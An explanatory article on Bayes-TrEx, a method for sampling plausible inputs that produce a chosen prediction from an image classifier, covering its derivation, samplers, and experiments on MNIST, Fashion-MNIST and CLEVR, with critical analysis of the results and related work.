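# Bayes-TrEx: finding inputs that reveal how a trained classifier behaves

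## The problem with the test set, and the first version of the method in 2020

Bayes-TrEx is a method for inspecting a trained classifier. The user names a prediction, such as an even split between two classes, and the method searches for plausible inputs that produce it. Serena Booth, Yilun Zhou, Ankit Shah and Julie Shah developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published it at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2021. A model's interesting behavior seldom appears in ordinary test data, so the method addresses the fairly narrow question of which inputs a person should look at to learn how the model behaves. "TrEx" stands for transparency by example, which means helping people predict a model's behavior by showing them well-chosen inputs and the model's responses.

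### Basic concepts

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each of a fixed list of classes. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a classifier that tells corgis from loaves of bread. The probability it gives to "corgi" is its prediction confidence in that class. The term can mislead, because a classifier that gives its answers 95% confidence may not be right 95% of the time. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that many modern networks are right less often than their confidence suggests. To measure how often a model is right, developers run it on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training.

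A level set is all the inputs on which a classifier gives the same specified prediction, much as a contour line on a map is all the points at one altitude. Every image that the example classifier scores at 50% corgi and 50% bread belongs to one level set. Many of those images don't help an inspector, because random-looking pixels can score 50–50 too. The inspector therefore needs a data distribution, which describes which inputs are plausible.

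For images, that description is usually a generator, a program or trained network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The space of all such lists is called the latent space, and it is far easier to search than the space of all pixel grids. One kind of trained generator, the variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them, and its pictures tend to be blurry. Another, the generative adversarial network (GAN), learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. Its pictures are sharper, but it can lose some of the variety of the original data.

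The "Bayes" in the name refers to how the method combines plausibility with the target prediction. *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (Zhou, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, splits the search into two parts. The prior depends on the input and measures how plausible it is before anyone runs the classifier on it. The likelihood depends on the model's prediction and measures how well the input produces the target prediction. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, a distribution in which an image has high probability only if it is both plausible and close to the target. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods sample from such a distribution by a random walk that spends more time where the probability is higher.

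### Choosing what to explain

Much research on understanding neural networks tries to explain single predictions. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's output, according to some scoring method. Booth and colleagues pointed out that such work has two stages, first finding an input worth explaining and then applying an explanation method to it. Researchers had focused on the second stage and had usually taken the inputs from the test set.

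A good classifier makes few confident mistakes and rarely splits its probability evenly between classes, so a test set holds few examples of either. The group later found only 12 ambiguous digits in a set of 10,000 handwritten ones. Enlarging the test set means labelling more data, and most of the new examples would be as ordinary as the old. Zhou notes that drawing random inputs and filtering them has the same problem, because nearly all of the draws are wasted when the behavior is rare. The thesis calls the neglected first step of choosing which inputs to examine the question of "what to explain".

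These problems don't make the test set a worse measure of average accuracy. Bayes-TrEx addresses only the first stage, finding inputs, and a better input does not fix a poor explanation. In another chapter, Zhou altered datasets so that accurate models had to rely on planted features, and several saliency methods failed to identify those features.

Booth and colleagues believed their work was the first devoted to finding inputs for explanation methods. Searching for revealing inputs was an older idea, though, and comparing their work with three earlier approaches makes it easier to judge what was new.

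Adversarial attacks are the best-known way to find inputs that reveal a classifier's behavior. An attacker makes a tiny, calculated change to the pixels of a correctly classified image, and the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer. Such images show that a network is fragile, but they reveal little about how it treats the inputs it will normally meet, because the altered images would not occur naturally. An exception came in 2018, when Zhao, Dua and Singh searched the latent space of a GAN for natural-looking images that fool a classifier. Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020) therefore overstated the point when they wrote, in *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, that all adversarial attacks leave the data distribution. Their next paper discussed the GAN work and distinguished it more precisely, noting that Zhao and colleagues looked near one given image, while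 the new method searches the whole distribution.

TensorFuzz, which Odena and colleagues published in 2019, adapts a software testing technique that repeatedly mutates inputs to find rare edge cases that make a network misbehave. Because it is designed to find rare inputs, it offers little help to someone who wants to see typical inputs near the border between two classes. A closer precedent is Scenic, a programming language by Fremont and colleagues for describing distributions of scenes. Its designers used it to find scenes on which a classifier clearly fails and add them to the training data. Booth and colleagues credited Scenic as an inspiration, but their method could target any prediction, including a confident and correct one.

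### From trust in robots to classifiers

Booth came to the subject by studying, as an undergraduate at Harvard, whether people trust robots too much (Booth 2016, *Piggybacking Robots*). A later conference paper, also called *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues 2017), describes experiments in which a wheeled robot waited at the door of a secure dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Of 16 people who met it alone, 3 let it in. Groups did so more often, in 10 of 14 cases. When the robot stood inside and asked to leave, 4 of 10 individuals let it out, a rate that did not differ significantly from the rate at which individuals let it in.

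These samples are small. By Robohub's count, the study had 108 participants, and only one stopped to ask whether the robot had permission to enter. Booth and colleagues found that 87% of those who recognised that the robot might be carrying a bomb still opened the door. They called this overtrust, an unfounded belief that the robot carries no risk and does not mean to deceive.

In an alumni profile published by Harvard's engineering school, Booth says that this project led to an interest in interpretability. People need information about how a machine behaves to decide sensibly whether to rely on it. At MIT, Booth joined the Interactive Robotics Group, which Julie Shah leads. Zhou says that Booth and Ankit Shah were working on a course project in late 2019 and invited Zhou to join. The three presented an early version at the AAAI meeting in 2020.

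### The January 2020 paper

In the first paper, dated January 2020, a classifier f turns an input x into a list of probabilities f(x), and the user specifies a target list p. Booth and colleagues searched for inputs with f(x) = p by sampling from the posterior, the distribution of plausible inputs given that f(x) = p. The more obvious method is to start from some image and adjust it step by step until the output matches, much as adversarial attacks do, but nothing in that procedure keeps the image plausible.

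Taken literally, that is impossible. The likelihood is zero for every input that misses the target by even a hair, and the inputs that hit it exactly are usually such a thin slice of the space that a random walk will never land on one. The paper therefore relaxes the target. It treats p as though it were a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one, written Dir(αf(x)). The average of such draws is the classifier's actual output f(x), and the number α controls how tightly they cluster around it. The likelihood of an input is then the density that this Dirichlet gives to the target. With z for a point in the latent space and g for the generator, the posterior becomes

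p(z | target) ∝ p(z) × Dir(p; αf(g(z))).

Suppose there are two classes and the target is an even split. The tolerance is quite loose when α is 10, the value used in the paper's first experiment. An image scored 70–30 then gets 40% of the likelihood of one scored 50–50, an image scored 80–20 gets about 11%, and an image scored 90–10 gets a little over 1%. Raising α to 100 would cut the 70–30 image's relative likelihood to about 1 in 4,000. Booth and colleagues note that the samples' predictions approach the target as α grows without limit, which assumes that the distribution contains inputs that can reach it.

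The paper draws samples with Metropolis-Hastings, one of the oldest MCMC methods. Many walkers start at random points in the latent space, and each repeatedly proposes a small random step and accepts or rejects it according to the posterior. After enough steps, the starting point should no longer matter. The method then samples with replacement from the walkers' last positions, so the same image can appear more than once in the final set. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on classifiers that are not neural networks.

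The first experiment used artificial images whose distribution was known exactly. Each image showed a triangle on top of a rectangle, and was fully determined by the rectangle's width and height and the triangle's height. Images with slim rectangles (average width 10) were called "rockets" and those with wide rectangles (average width 30) were called "houses", though widths varied considerably within each class. A classifier trained on 16,000 such images reached 97.3% accuracy.

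Booth and colleagues then sampled images for three targets. With the target at 99.9% "house", the classifier's confidence in the samples averaged 94.9% and never fell below 84.1%. For rockets, the average was also 94.9% and the minimum was 86.4%. The relaxation itself may explain part of the shortfall, because with α at 10 and a target of 99.9%, the Dirichlet likelihood peaks at an output of about 98%. For an even split, the sampled images averaged 51.0%, and the classifier's confidence in each class stayed between 45% and 55%. Some of these ambiguous images had proportions midway between a house and a rocket. Others were extreme drawings that fit neither description well, such as ones with a very low rectangle. The paper plots the samples beside 3,000 random draws to show that the search finds many more ambiguous images, but it gives no count.

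A variation on this experiment changed the data distribution but kept the same classifier. The authors drew a circle at a random place on each image, a feature absent from the classifier's training data. Average confidence fell by 1.6% for rockets and rose by 1.1% for houses, with accuracy unchanged in both cases. On ambiguous images, confidence rose by 4.9% and accuracy by 15%, a result that the authors called curious and did not explain. The procedure matters more than these numbers because it lets an inspector test how a classifier will treat a kind of input that its training data lacked.

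The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Nobody can write down the true distribution of these images, so the authors trained a VAE and a GAN, each with a latent space of five numbers. They set three targets: equal probability for all ten digits, 46% each for 1 and 7 with 1% for every other digit, and 46% each for 8 and 9 with 1% for every other digit. They scored the samples by averaging the absolute difference between target and output over all digits and images. The last column of the table gives the score for an image that the classifier assigns entirely to one of the target digits, which would be a complete failure to find ambiguity.

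| Target | VAE | GAN | Output of 100% for one target digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits equal | 1.83% | 5.93% | 18.0% |
| 1 and 7 | 6.22% | 7.92% | 10.8% |
| 8 and 9 | 7.66% | 5.31% | 10.8% |

Booth and colleagues took their figures as evidence that the samples lie around the target. This seems right for the VAE and the ten-way split. The two-digit results are weaker than they look, because averaging over ten digits makes the gaps seem small. An output of roughly 86% for "1" and 6% for "7" would produce a deviation of 7.92%, and few people would call that output ambiguous.

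The pictures are more persuasive, at least for the VAE. Its samples between 1 and 7 mostly show a short horizontal stroke, and those between 8 and 9 have a lower loop smaller than the upper one. The ten-way samples look like several faint digits laid over each other. With the GAN, the final draw contained fewer than ten distinct images for each target, and some looked like pen strokes that form no digit.

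The authors attribute the shortage to overconfidence, because the classifier gave such high probabilities on sharp GAN images that there were hardly any ambiguous ones to find. That is plausible, but a random walk that got stuck would also return a handful of repeated images, and the January paper includes no test to distinguish the two explanations. Confidence on sharp, readable digits is also not a fault if the answers are right.

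One plan at the end of the paper, which became central to the published method, was to train a generator on every class except one and then search for images that the classifier confidently assigns to the missing class. If the generator cannot produce images of that class, every such image is a high-confidence misclassification, and nobody has to label anything to find it.

### Bayes-Probe

In February 2020 the group released a second paper, in which they called the method Bayes-Probe; they adopted the title *Bayes-TrEx* in a later revision. Booth and colleagues moved beyond the toy world and the digits to two more datasets, Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and CLEVR, which contains computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They also added a second sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to choose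 its steps and so wanders less than a random walk. It requires gradients from both the generator and the classifier. The CLEVR renderer does not supply gradients, so they kept the random walk for that dataset.

The later method also replaced the Dirichlet distribution with a Gaussian around the classifier's output. The paper gives no reason for the change, but extreme targets may have played a part. If a target gives a class a probability of exactly zero, the Dirichlet density there is zero, infinite or undefined, except in borderline cases, so it cannot rank inputs by how close they come to the target. The January paper avoided this problem by using targets such as 99.9% and 1%, but the later method looks for confident predictions with a target of exactly 1, which leaves zero for every other class. A Gaussian can handle that target, and it can also score the probability of one class while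 ignoring the others.

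## How the published method finds an example

The published method has the same aim as the January 2020 version, which is to sample plausible inputs x for which f(x) = p. Booth and colleagues write the distribution of such inputs as

p(x | f(x) = p) ∝ p(x) × p(f(x) = p | x).

The first factor on the right is the prior, and the second is the likelihood, which is again zero for every input that misses the target.

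If the latent space has only two dimensions, the images that the corgi classifier scores at exactly 50–50 typically form a curve, which has no area. Every point off the curve has zero density, so a random walk has no information about which direction is better, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has no slope to follow. A target of 100% is even harder for the digit classifier in these experiments. It ends in a softmax layer, which turns raw scores into probabilities and in exact arithmetic never outputs 1, so the level set for that target is empty.

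### Widening the level set

Booth and colleagues get around this by accepting near misses. They introduce a list of random numbers u, one for each class, and treat each as a draw from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the classifier's output:

uᵢ | x ~ N(f(x)ᵢ, σ²).

They then ask which inputs would make u equal the target p. Nobody adds noise to the classifier itself. The random numbers are a device for turning "hit or miss" into a graded score, and with the constants dropped the posterior becomes

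p(x | u = p) ∝ p(x) × exp(−‖f(x) − p‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖f(x) − p‖² is the sum of the squared gaps between output and target.

The relaxation width σ sets the tolerance for missing the target. At σ = 0.05, the value used in all the published experiments, an input with a single probability that misses its target by 0.10 gets 13.5% of the weight of a perfect match. At σ = 0.5 it gets 98%, so the target hardly matters and the samples look like ordinary draws from the data distribution. At σ = 0.01 it gets only about 2 parts in 10²², so the walk is almost limited to exact matches. Booth and colleagues mention the option of starting with a wide σ and narrowing it gradually, and their later extension to robots chooses the width automatically.

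One sentence in both the preprint and the conference version has α where it should have σ. This could mislead readers of the January paper, where α was the Dirichlet setting and a larger value made the search stricter, because a larger σ makes the search looser.

As σ shrinks towards zero, the samples approach the exact posterior, provided that the target is reachable. Even then, how often an input is sampled depends on both its plausibility and how quickly the classifier's output changes around it. Where the output changes slowly, more inputs fall within the tolerance, so those parts of the level set get more samples than equally plausible parts where the output changes quickly.

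### Shortcuts for the common targets

The list u has one entry per class, so it is awkward to use when there are hundreds of classes. For the two most useful kinds of target, Booth and colleagues reduce it to one or two numbers.

To find inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to class i, the method uses only that class's probability, with u | x ~ N(f(x)ᵢ, σ²) and a target of 1. It doesn't need the other classes' probabilities because all the probabilities add up to one, so the others must be near zero when class i's is near one.

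An even split between classes i and j takes two numbers:

u₁ | x ~ N(|f(x)ᵢ − f(x)ⱼ|, σ₁²), with target 0;

u₂ | x ~ N(min(f(x)ᵢ, f(x)ⱼ) − max f(x)ₖ, σ₂²), with target 0.5, where k runs over all the other classes.

The first number is the difference between the probabilities of the two chosen classes, and the second is how far both are above the highest probability among the other classes. Suppose a three-class classifier outputs (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and the first two classes are the chosen pair. The difference between them is 0, which matches its target. Their lead over the third class is 0.49 − 0.02 = 0.47, which is 0.03 below its target of 0.5. With both widths set to 0.05, this input gets 84% of the weight of a perfect match.

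The gap alone isn't enough to identify an image that is ambiguous between two classes. For an output of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), the gap is only 0.01, but the probability is split almost evenly among three classes. The lead is zero, which is 0.5 away from its target, so the weight is almost zero. To find images that are equally ambiguous among all ten digits, the group used a single number, the difference between the highest and lowest probability, with a target of zero.

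### One step of the search

As in the January version, the search takes place in the latent space, where the generator g turns a point z into an image. The relaxed posterior there is

p(z | u = p) ∝ p(z) × exp(−‖f(g(z)) − p‖² / 2σ²).

Working with z also makes the prior easy to compute, because the latent numbers follow a standard Gaussian by design. There is no practical way to compute the probability that a GAN assigns to a given image. In *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling*, Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) prove a general result that justifies sampling z instead of images. If z is sampled in proportion to its prior times a score for g(z), the resulting images follow the corresponding posterior over images, even when several values of z produce the same image.

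Now suppose the target is a confidence of 1 in some class, with σ = 0.05. Relative to a perfect match, an image with confidence 0.95 has a weight of 0.61 and one with confidence 0.90 has a weight of 0.135. The walker stands at a point whose image gets 0.90. It proposes a small random move, the generator draws the new image, and the classifier gives it 0.95. Suppose the new point is also half as plausible under the prior, which with a standard Gaussian means that its squared distance from the centre has grown by about 1.39. The ratio of new posterior to old is

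0.5 × (0.607 / 0.135) = 2.24.

The Metropolis rule accepts every move with a ratio of at least 1, so the walker makes this move. The reverse move has a ratio of 1/2.24, or 0.45, so the rule accepts it 45% of the time. After a rejection, the walker stays where it is and its current image counts as another sample.

These backward steps let the walk give up some confidence for plausibility, which a plain optimiser of confidence would never do.

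### The data distribution sets the question

The data distribution does not have to match the classifier's training data, as the January test with added circles had already shown. Booth and colleagues consider this flexibility a main strength of the method, and they use four relations between the two distributions.

| Inputs to search | Relation to the training data | What a confident prediction means |
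|---|---|---|
| The same kind as in training | Equal | An ordinary, typical example of the class |
| The same kind, with the target class left out | Subset | A mistake, since the right answer cannot be that class |
| Scenes with a new object (cones) and no cubes, when the target is "cube" | Overlapping | The classifier treats some other shape, perhaps the new one, as a cube |
| Handwritten digits, for a classifier trained on photographed house numbers | Disjoint | The classifier is sure of its answer in a new domain, rightly or wrongly |

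The subset case implements the plan from the end of the January paper. How certain it is that the examples found are classifier mistakes depends on the generator. A CLEVR scene is rendered from an explicit list of objects, so leaving cubes off the list keeps them out of the picture. A GAN trained on every digit except 4 gives less certainty, because it could blend strokes of other digits into something a person would read as a 4, so someone has to look at the results.

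In tests with new classes, the training and search distributions can also be fully disjoint. The group trained one digit classifier only on 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 and searched images from a GAN trained only on 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. If the GAN generates only the digits it was trained on, any confident answer from the classifier is wrong. With CLEVR the distributions overlap, because a random scene may contain no cone, as in one of the published samples.

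### Samplers and running time

For CLEVR, the latent space is the scene description, which gives the shape, colour, position and other properties of each object. Bayes-TrEx keeps the random walk here because gradients are not available. The walk changes continuous properties, such as position, by a small amount drawn from a Gaussian. For discrete properties, such as colour, it draws from the list of options, with the current value the most likely.

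For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the group used the No-U-Turn sampler, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that follows a simulated trajectory and stops it when it starts to double back. For a target of 1 and a current confidence c, the slope that guides the trajectory is

−z + ((1 − c) / σ²) × ∇c,

where ∇c is the direction in which confidence rises fastest. The first term pulls towards the centre of the latent space, where points are most plausible. The second pulls towards the target, with a multiplier of 40 when c is 0.90 and only 4 when c is 0.99. Far from the target it can fail. If the classifier gives the class almost exactly zero probability across a wide region, ∇c is almost zero as well, and the sampler has little but the prior to guide it.

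The learned generators for these two datasets again had five latent dimensions. The group drew 2,000 samples for each MNIST or Fashion-MNIST target and 500 for each CLEVR target, where rendering is slow. They report 1.18 seconds per step for MNIST, 1.96 for Fashion-MNIST and 3.75 for CLEVR on a single GeForce 1080 graphics card, which comes to about 39, 65 and 31 minutes per target. Running all 45 pairs of MNIST digits once would take about 30 hours.

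### When to stop, and what the samples leave out

Booth and colleagues say they chose the figures of 500 and 2,000 based on how well the sampler seemed to work and how much computing they had available, rather than from theory. They call the choice of a stopping point an open problem. The stricter checks they cite need either a trusted reference sampler or a posterior with a special mathematical form, and the team had neither. For one CLEVR target, a prediction of five cubes in scenes that contained cones instead, they drew 1,500 samples, which took about 94 minutes.

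A run can miss whole groups of examples even when all its samples have confidences near the target. If a classifier mistakes some 6s and some 9s for 4s, the two kinds of mistake may lie in separate parts of the latent space, with no inputs near the target confidence between them. A sampler that finds the 6s can then return 2,000 close matches without ever reaching a 9. Booth and colleagues left for future work both estimating how much of the level set a run covers and developing tools to group the examples it finds.

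The samples also don't show how common a behaviour is. The Metropolis rule uses only ratios of posterior values, so the overall probability that a plausible input falls near the target cancels out. A run could therefore return the same images whether the classifier makes a particular mistake once in a hundred inputs or once in a million. To estimate the rate, an inspector needs ordinary random draws or a separate calculation.

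### Better generators and larger latent spaces

A search can only find images that its generator can produce. Booth and colleagues measured their generators with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores meaning a closer match. The GANs trained on all classes scored 11.83 on MNIST and 29.44 on Fashion-MNIST, while the VAEs scored 72.33 and 87.89. Training a generator for high-resolution photographs also took a lot of computation.

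Five latent numbers are enough for a small grey digit but not for a detailed photograph. The Bayes-TrEx group said that MCMC in high-dimensional latent spaces was an open problem and that their method was limited to low-dimensional ones. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched for classifier errors with VAEs, GANs and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. Stable Diffusion's latent space had 16,384 dimensions.

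The search used a genetic algorithm instead of MCMC. It started from an image that the classifier got right, then repeatedly mixed and mutated latent points until the classifier made a mistake. VAEs were good enough for MNIST, while the diffusion model did better on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In some cases, far fewer errors counted after people checked the images. On MNIST, with the larger mutations, the diffusion search produced an error from all 87 starting images, but assessors agreed that only 35 of the results were digits, and 12 still showed the original digit. For photographs of pizza, 63 of 73 results passed both checks.

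A more direct approach is to run gradients through the diffusion model. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, keep a pretrained model fixed and attach a smaller network that steers it. They first generate an image from random noise, then adjust the steering network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong label, with a penalty for changing the image too much. On ImageNet this took about 25 classifier evaluations per failure for two of the three classifiers and 17 for the third, against about 2,500 for a GAN-based search. Running time fell much less, from 109 seconds to 94 for one classifier, because each adjustment requires computing gradients back through the whole diffusion process. Human raters judged that the original object was still present 79% of the time, compared with 29% for the GAN search, though the survey used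 only 20 images from each method.

However, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) point out in *NatADiff* that simply adding the classifier's gradient to the diffusion process often brings back an old problem, producing a normal picture with a nearly invisible adversarial change. They weaken that effect by averaging the classifier's output over transformed copies of the image, and steer the diffusion model towards pictures that combine features of the true class and the wrong one. Their images fooled other classifiers more often than those of earlier methods and were statistically closer to natural errors. The steering also assumes what natural errors look like, so the search will favour mistakes of that kind.

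These three searches handle photographs that the published Bayes-TrEx could not, but they don't sample from the posterior. Each run looks for one failure, and the collected failures aren't guaranteed to be representative of all the plausible ones.

Other researchers have kept the posterior and changed the sampler. Venkatraman and colleagues note that MCMC is slow to explore the latent spaces of GANs and similar models, so they train a diffusion model to produce latent samples directly. Takao, Bellchambers and colleagues (2026), in *Noise, Denoise, Correct*, keep the Metropolis rule but propose each move by adding noise to the current image and using a diffusion model to remove it. These proposals already follow the prior, so the prior cancels from the ratio. In the worked step above, the move from 0.90 to 0.95 would have a ratio of 4.48 regardless of how plausible the new image was. The sampler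 needs no gradients from the system under study, so it would suit a renderer like CLEVR's.

It does not make an unguided random walk fast. Takao and colleagues tested it on reconstructing the starting state of a simulated fluid, not on classifiers. Many of the unguided walks got stuck early. In the strongly nonlinear, low-noise case, their average relative error was 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a version that steered each proposal towards the observed data.

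## What the experiments found, and how far the numbers go

Booth and colleagues tested Bayes-TrEx on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the clothes, shoes and bags of Fashion-MNIST, and the rendered scenes of CLEVR. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each have ten classes. The CLEVR classifier assigns probabilities to object counts such as "one cube" or "two blue spheres". The team trained its own classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CLEVR, it used one from the dataset's creators that is right only about 60% of the time.

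Bayes-TrEx begins with an easy task, finding ordinary inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to a class. Over ten runs, average confidence was at least 99.8% for every digit and at least 98.3% for every Fashion-MNIST class. The CLEVR samples averaged 94.3% for "five spheres" and 89.2% for "two blue spheres". The standard deviation for "two blue spheres" was 24.5 percentage points, so confidence for some of those scenes was far below the target.

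### Confident mistakes

To find mistakes, the researchers left the target class out of the data distribution, so that any confident answer for that class should be wrong. The classifier answered "one cube" with 93.5% confidence for a CLEVR scene of three cylinders and two spheres. The 15,000 test images already included eight errors of that kind with confidence of at least 85%, so an inspector could have found such errors without a search. The result for "two cylinders" is stronger evidence for the method, because the test set had no confident errors for that answer, and the search produced a scene with no cylinders that the classifier got wrong with 90.2% confidence.

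That scene was far from typical of its runs, as the averages in the paper's appendix make clear.

| Target, with that shape left out of the scenes | Confident errors in the test set | Average confidence of the samples (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One cylinder | 15 | 0.972 ± 0.021 |
| One cube | 8 | 0.929 ± 0.062 |
| One sphere | 5 | 0.843 ± 0.266 |
| Two cylinders | 0 | 0.545 ± 0.230 |

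With σ at 0.05, a scene scored at 0.545 gets about 10⁻¹⁸ of the weight of a perfect match, while one scored at 0.902 gets about 15%. A walk that had settled would hardly ever visit scenes scored near 0.545 unless scenes scored near 0.902 were extremely rare. More probably, many of the walks had not settled after 500 samples.

The samples also fell further short of their target confidence when the test set contained fewer errors. Four targets are too few to establish a pattern, but a random walk without gradients would plausibly behave this way, which would make the search least reliable where an inspector needs it most. One scene is enough to prove that the classifier can make the mistake, but it doesn't support the paper's general description of the confidences as tightly concentrated around their targets. The main table includes the "one cube" average, but the "two cylinders" average appears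 only in the appendix.

For the digits and clothes, the group trained each GAN on every class but one. The digit classifier's confidence in the missing class averaged between 95.3% and 99.0% on the resulting samples. It classified some thin 8s as 1s, and certain styles of 6 and 9 as 4s. The clothing classifier confused sneakers with ankle boots in both directions, and was often highly confident that chunky shoes were bags.

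Booth and colleagues call the digit mistakes intuitive because a person might make them too. This also makes them hard to count. If a person could read a thin 8 as a 1, it is unclear whether the classifier or the GAN is at fault. The paper doesn't report how many samples a human reader confirmed as mistakes. The shoes classified as bags are more convincing mistakes, because few people would confuse the two.

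The search failed outright for trousers, and the group doesn't report why. Perhaps nothing else in the distribution looks like trousers to this classifier, or perhaps the sampler started where the probability of "trousers" was almost flat and had no slope to follow.

### Finding the object responsible

A confident mistake is more useful if the person inspecting the classifier can tell what caused it. For the "one cube" scene, the researchers used SmoothGrad, a saliency method that measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel and averages the result over many noisy copies of the image. The resulting map highlighted a red metal cylinder at the front. They then removed each object in turn. Removing that cylinder had the largest effect, lowering the confidence from 93.5% to 29.0%. In another scene, the classifier wrongly gave "one sphere" a confidence of 97.1%, and removing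 a small red cylinder lowered it to 0.1%.

The removals are much better evidence than the maps. In one of five further scenes that Booth and colleagues examined, the map mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but removing either left the prediction unchanged. The cause was a grey cone that the map barely marked. Someone with only the map would have picked the wrong objects. However, an object can't be deleted from a photograph as cleanly as from a rendered scene.

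Later work by three members of the team gave stronger reasons for caution. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested five saliency methods, including SmoothGrad, on models trained to rely on a known feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then added an artifact, such as a watermark or a blurred border, to every image with one of the two labels. A model that scores well on such data must be using the artifact, so nearly all of the saliency should fall in the region where the artifact can appear.

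Of 100 models, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. On those 70, none of the five methods consistently assigned enough saliency to the artifact. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% of its saliency in the right region, which covered about 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The methods often did worse when the model relied on the absence of a watermark than on its presence. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first test a saliency method on models known to use certain features. The removals in CLEVR served a similar purpose for individual scenes.

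*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad family of scoring methods, a score of zero does not in general mean the output is insensitive to a feature, nor does a positive score mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. The theorem covers methods that are "complete" (the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline) and "linear" (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores). It does not cover plain gradients, which have their own well-known failures.

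### Ambiguous images

Ten classes make 45 possible pairs. Using VAEs, Bayes-TrEx found images that split the classifier's probability evenly between two classes for 38 pairs of digits and 28 pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes. The test sets contained 12 digits and 162 Fashion-MNIST images for which the classifier had 40% to 60% confidence in each of two classes. The digits covered 10 pairs, and the Fashion-MNIST images covered 12.

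The search clearly covered more pairs than the test set, but it also used more images, and they came from a different source. It drew 2,000 samples for each pair, or 90,000 in all, from a VAE that produces blurry images, while the test set had 10,000 real images. The paper doesn't report how many pairs would be covered by drawing 90,000 random images from the same VAE and keeping the ambiguous ones. That baseline would have shown how much the search itself added.

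The group also searched for images with intermediate confidence splits, moving in steps of 10 percentage points from 100% "8" to 100% "9" and from 100% T-shirt to 100% trousers. Between 8 and 9, the lower loop shrank to a stroke. Two legs appeared even in images with a target of only 10% trousers, which suggests that legs matter a great deal to that classifier. Near the ends of the range, the samples drifted from their targets. For a target of 10% "8" and 90% "9", the average output was 3.0% and 93.6%. An image scored as 100% "9" misses both targets by 10 percentage points and gets only about 2% of the weight of an exact match, but such images are probably common enough to shift the average anyway.

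With the GAN, ambiguous images were rare, as in the January experiments. This time Booth and colleagues tested whether this was because the sampler was getting stuck or because the classifier is rarely uncertain about sharp, realistic digits. They trained a new classifier to split its probability evenly between each digit and the next, so that it scored every 0 as half 0 and half 1, for example. The search then succeeded for all ten pairs with the same GAN, and they concluded that the second explanation was correct.

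The control shows that the sampler can succeed with the GAN, but its search was much easier. For the new classifier, every ordinary 0 is a valid answer to the 0–1 target, so roughly one random image in ten would do. For the normal classifier, the ambiguous images probably form a thin slice of the latent space. Some must exist, because the GAN's images and the classifier's outputs both change continuously, so any path from a confident 1 to a confident 7 has to cross a point where two classes tie for first place. A thinner slice makes ambiguous images both rarer and harder for the sampler to find, so the two explanations are not really alternatives. Counting ambiguous images among a large number of random GAN draws would have measured their rarity directly.

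If Booth and colleagues are right that the classifier is rarely uncertain about sharp digits, it may be uncertain about the VAE's images because they are blurred. To show that the VAE examples are in-distribution, they plotted the examples' latent points in two dimensions and found them close to ordinary draws from the VAE. This shows that the images are typical of the VAE's output, but not that they are typical of real handwritten digits, which the VAE's images matched far less closely than the GAN's did. The examples are therefore safest to read as showing the classifier's boundaries among slightly blurred images.

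An even split also need not mean that an image is ambiguous to a person, as the Bayes-TrEx paper acknowledges. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) searched the 300 MNIST test images on which a standard classifier was most uncertain for ones that a person might read in two ways. They picked out 18, and considered only a few of those clearly ambiguous. They then generated digits meant to lie between two classes, without using any of the classifiers being tested. Classifiers trained on ordinary digits gave their two highest probabilities to the intended pair for only 32% of these images. When similar ambiguous images were added to the training data, the figure rose to 95%. A normal classifier is therefore often uncertain about images that are clear to people, and often fails to rank the two intended classes highest when an image is ambiguous.

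The search found no ambiguous scenes in CLEVR. Bayes-TrEx attributes this to the classifier's overconfidence, which is a reasonable explanation given its 60% accuracy. But the CLEVR experiment had no control, and it used the same random-walk sampler that struggled with "two cylinders".

### Classes missing from the training data

A deployed classifier will sometimes encounter objects it has no class for. To test this, the group added cones to the CLEVR scenes and removed the cubes. The search found a scene that the classifier scored at 98.5% for "one cube" and another at 92.5% for "five cubes". It also found scenes in which the classifier mistook cones for spheres or cylinders. The sampler did well in this experiment, with averages between 92.1% and 98.3% for the four targets.

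The Fashion-MNIST version used a classifier trained on pullovers, dresses, sandals, shirts and ankle boots, and a GAN trained on the other five classes. The classifier confidently labeled sneakers as sandals and ankle boots, which is unsurprising. It also labeled various bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots.

Booth and colleagues emphasize the bags as evidence that the search reveals what the test set hides, because the test-set confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier mistakes each class for each other one, shows no bags mistaken for ankle boots. However, the matrix appears to belong to the ordinary ten-class classifier, which was trained on bags. The five-class classifier was not, and it could not answer "bag", so it had to assign every bag to another class. Running the test set's bags through the five-class classifier would have been the fair comparison, and might well have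 exposed the same error.

### House numbers and handwritten digits

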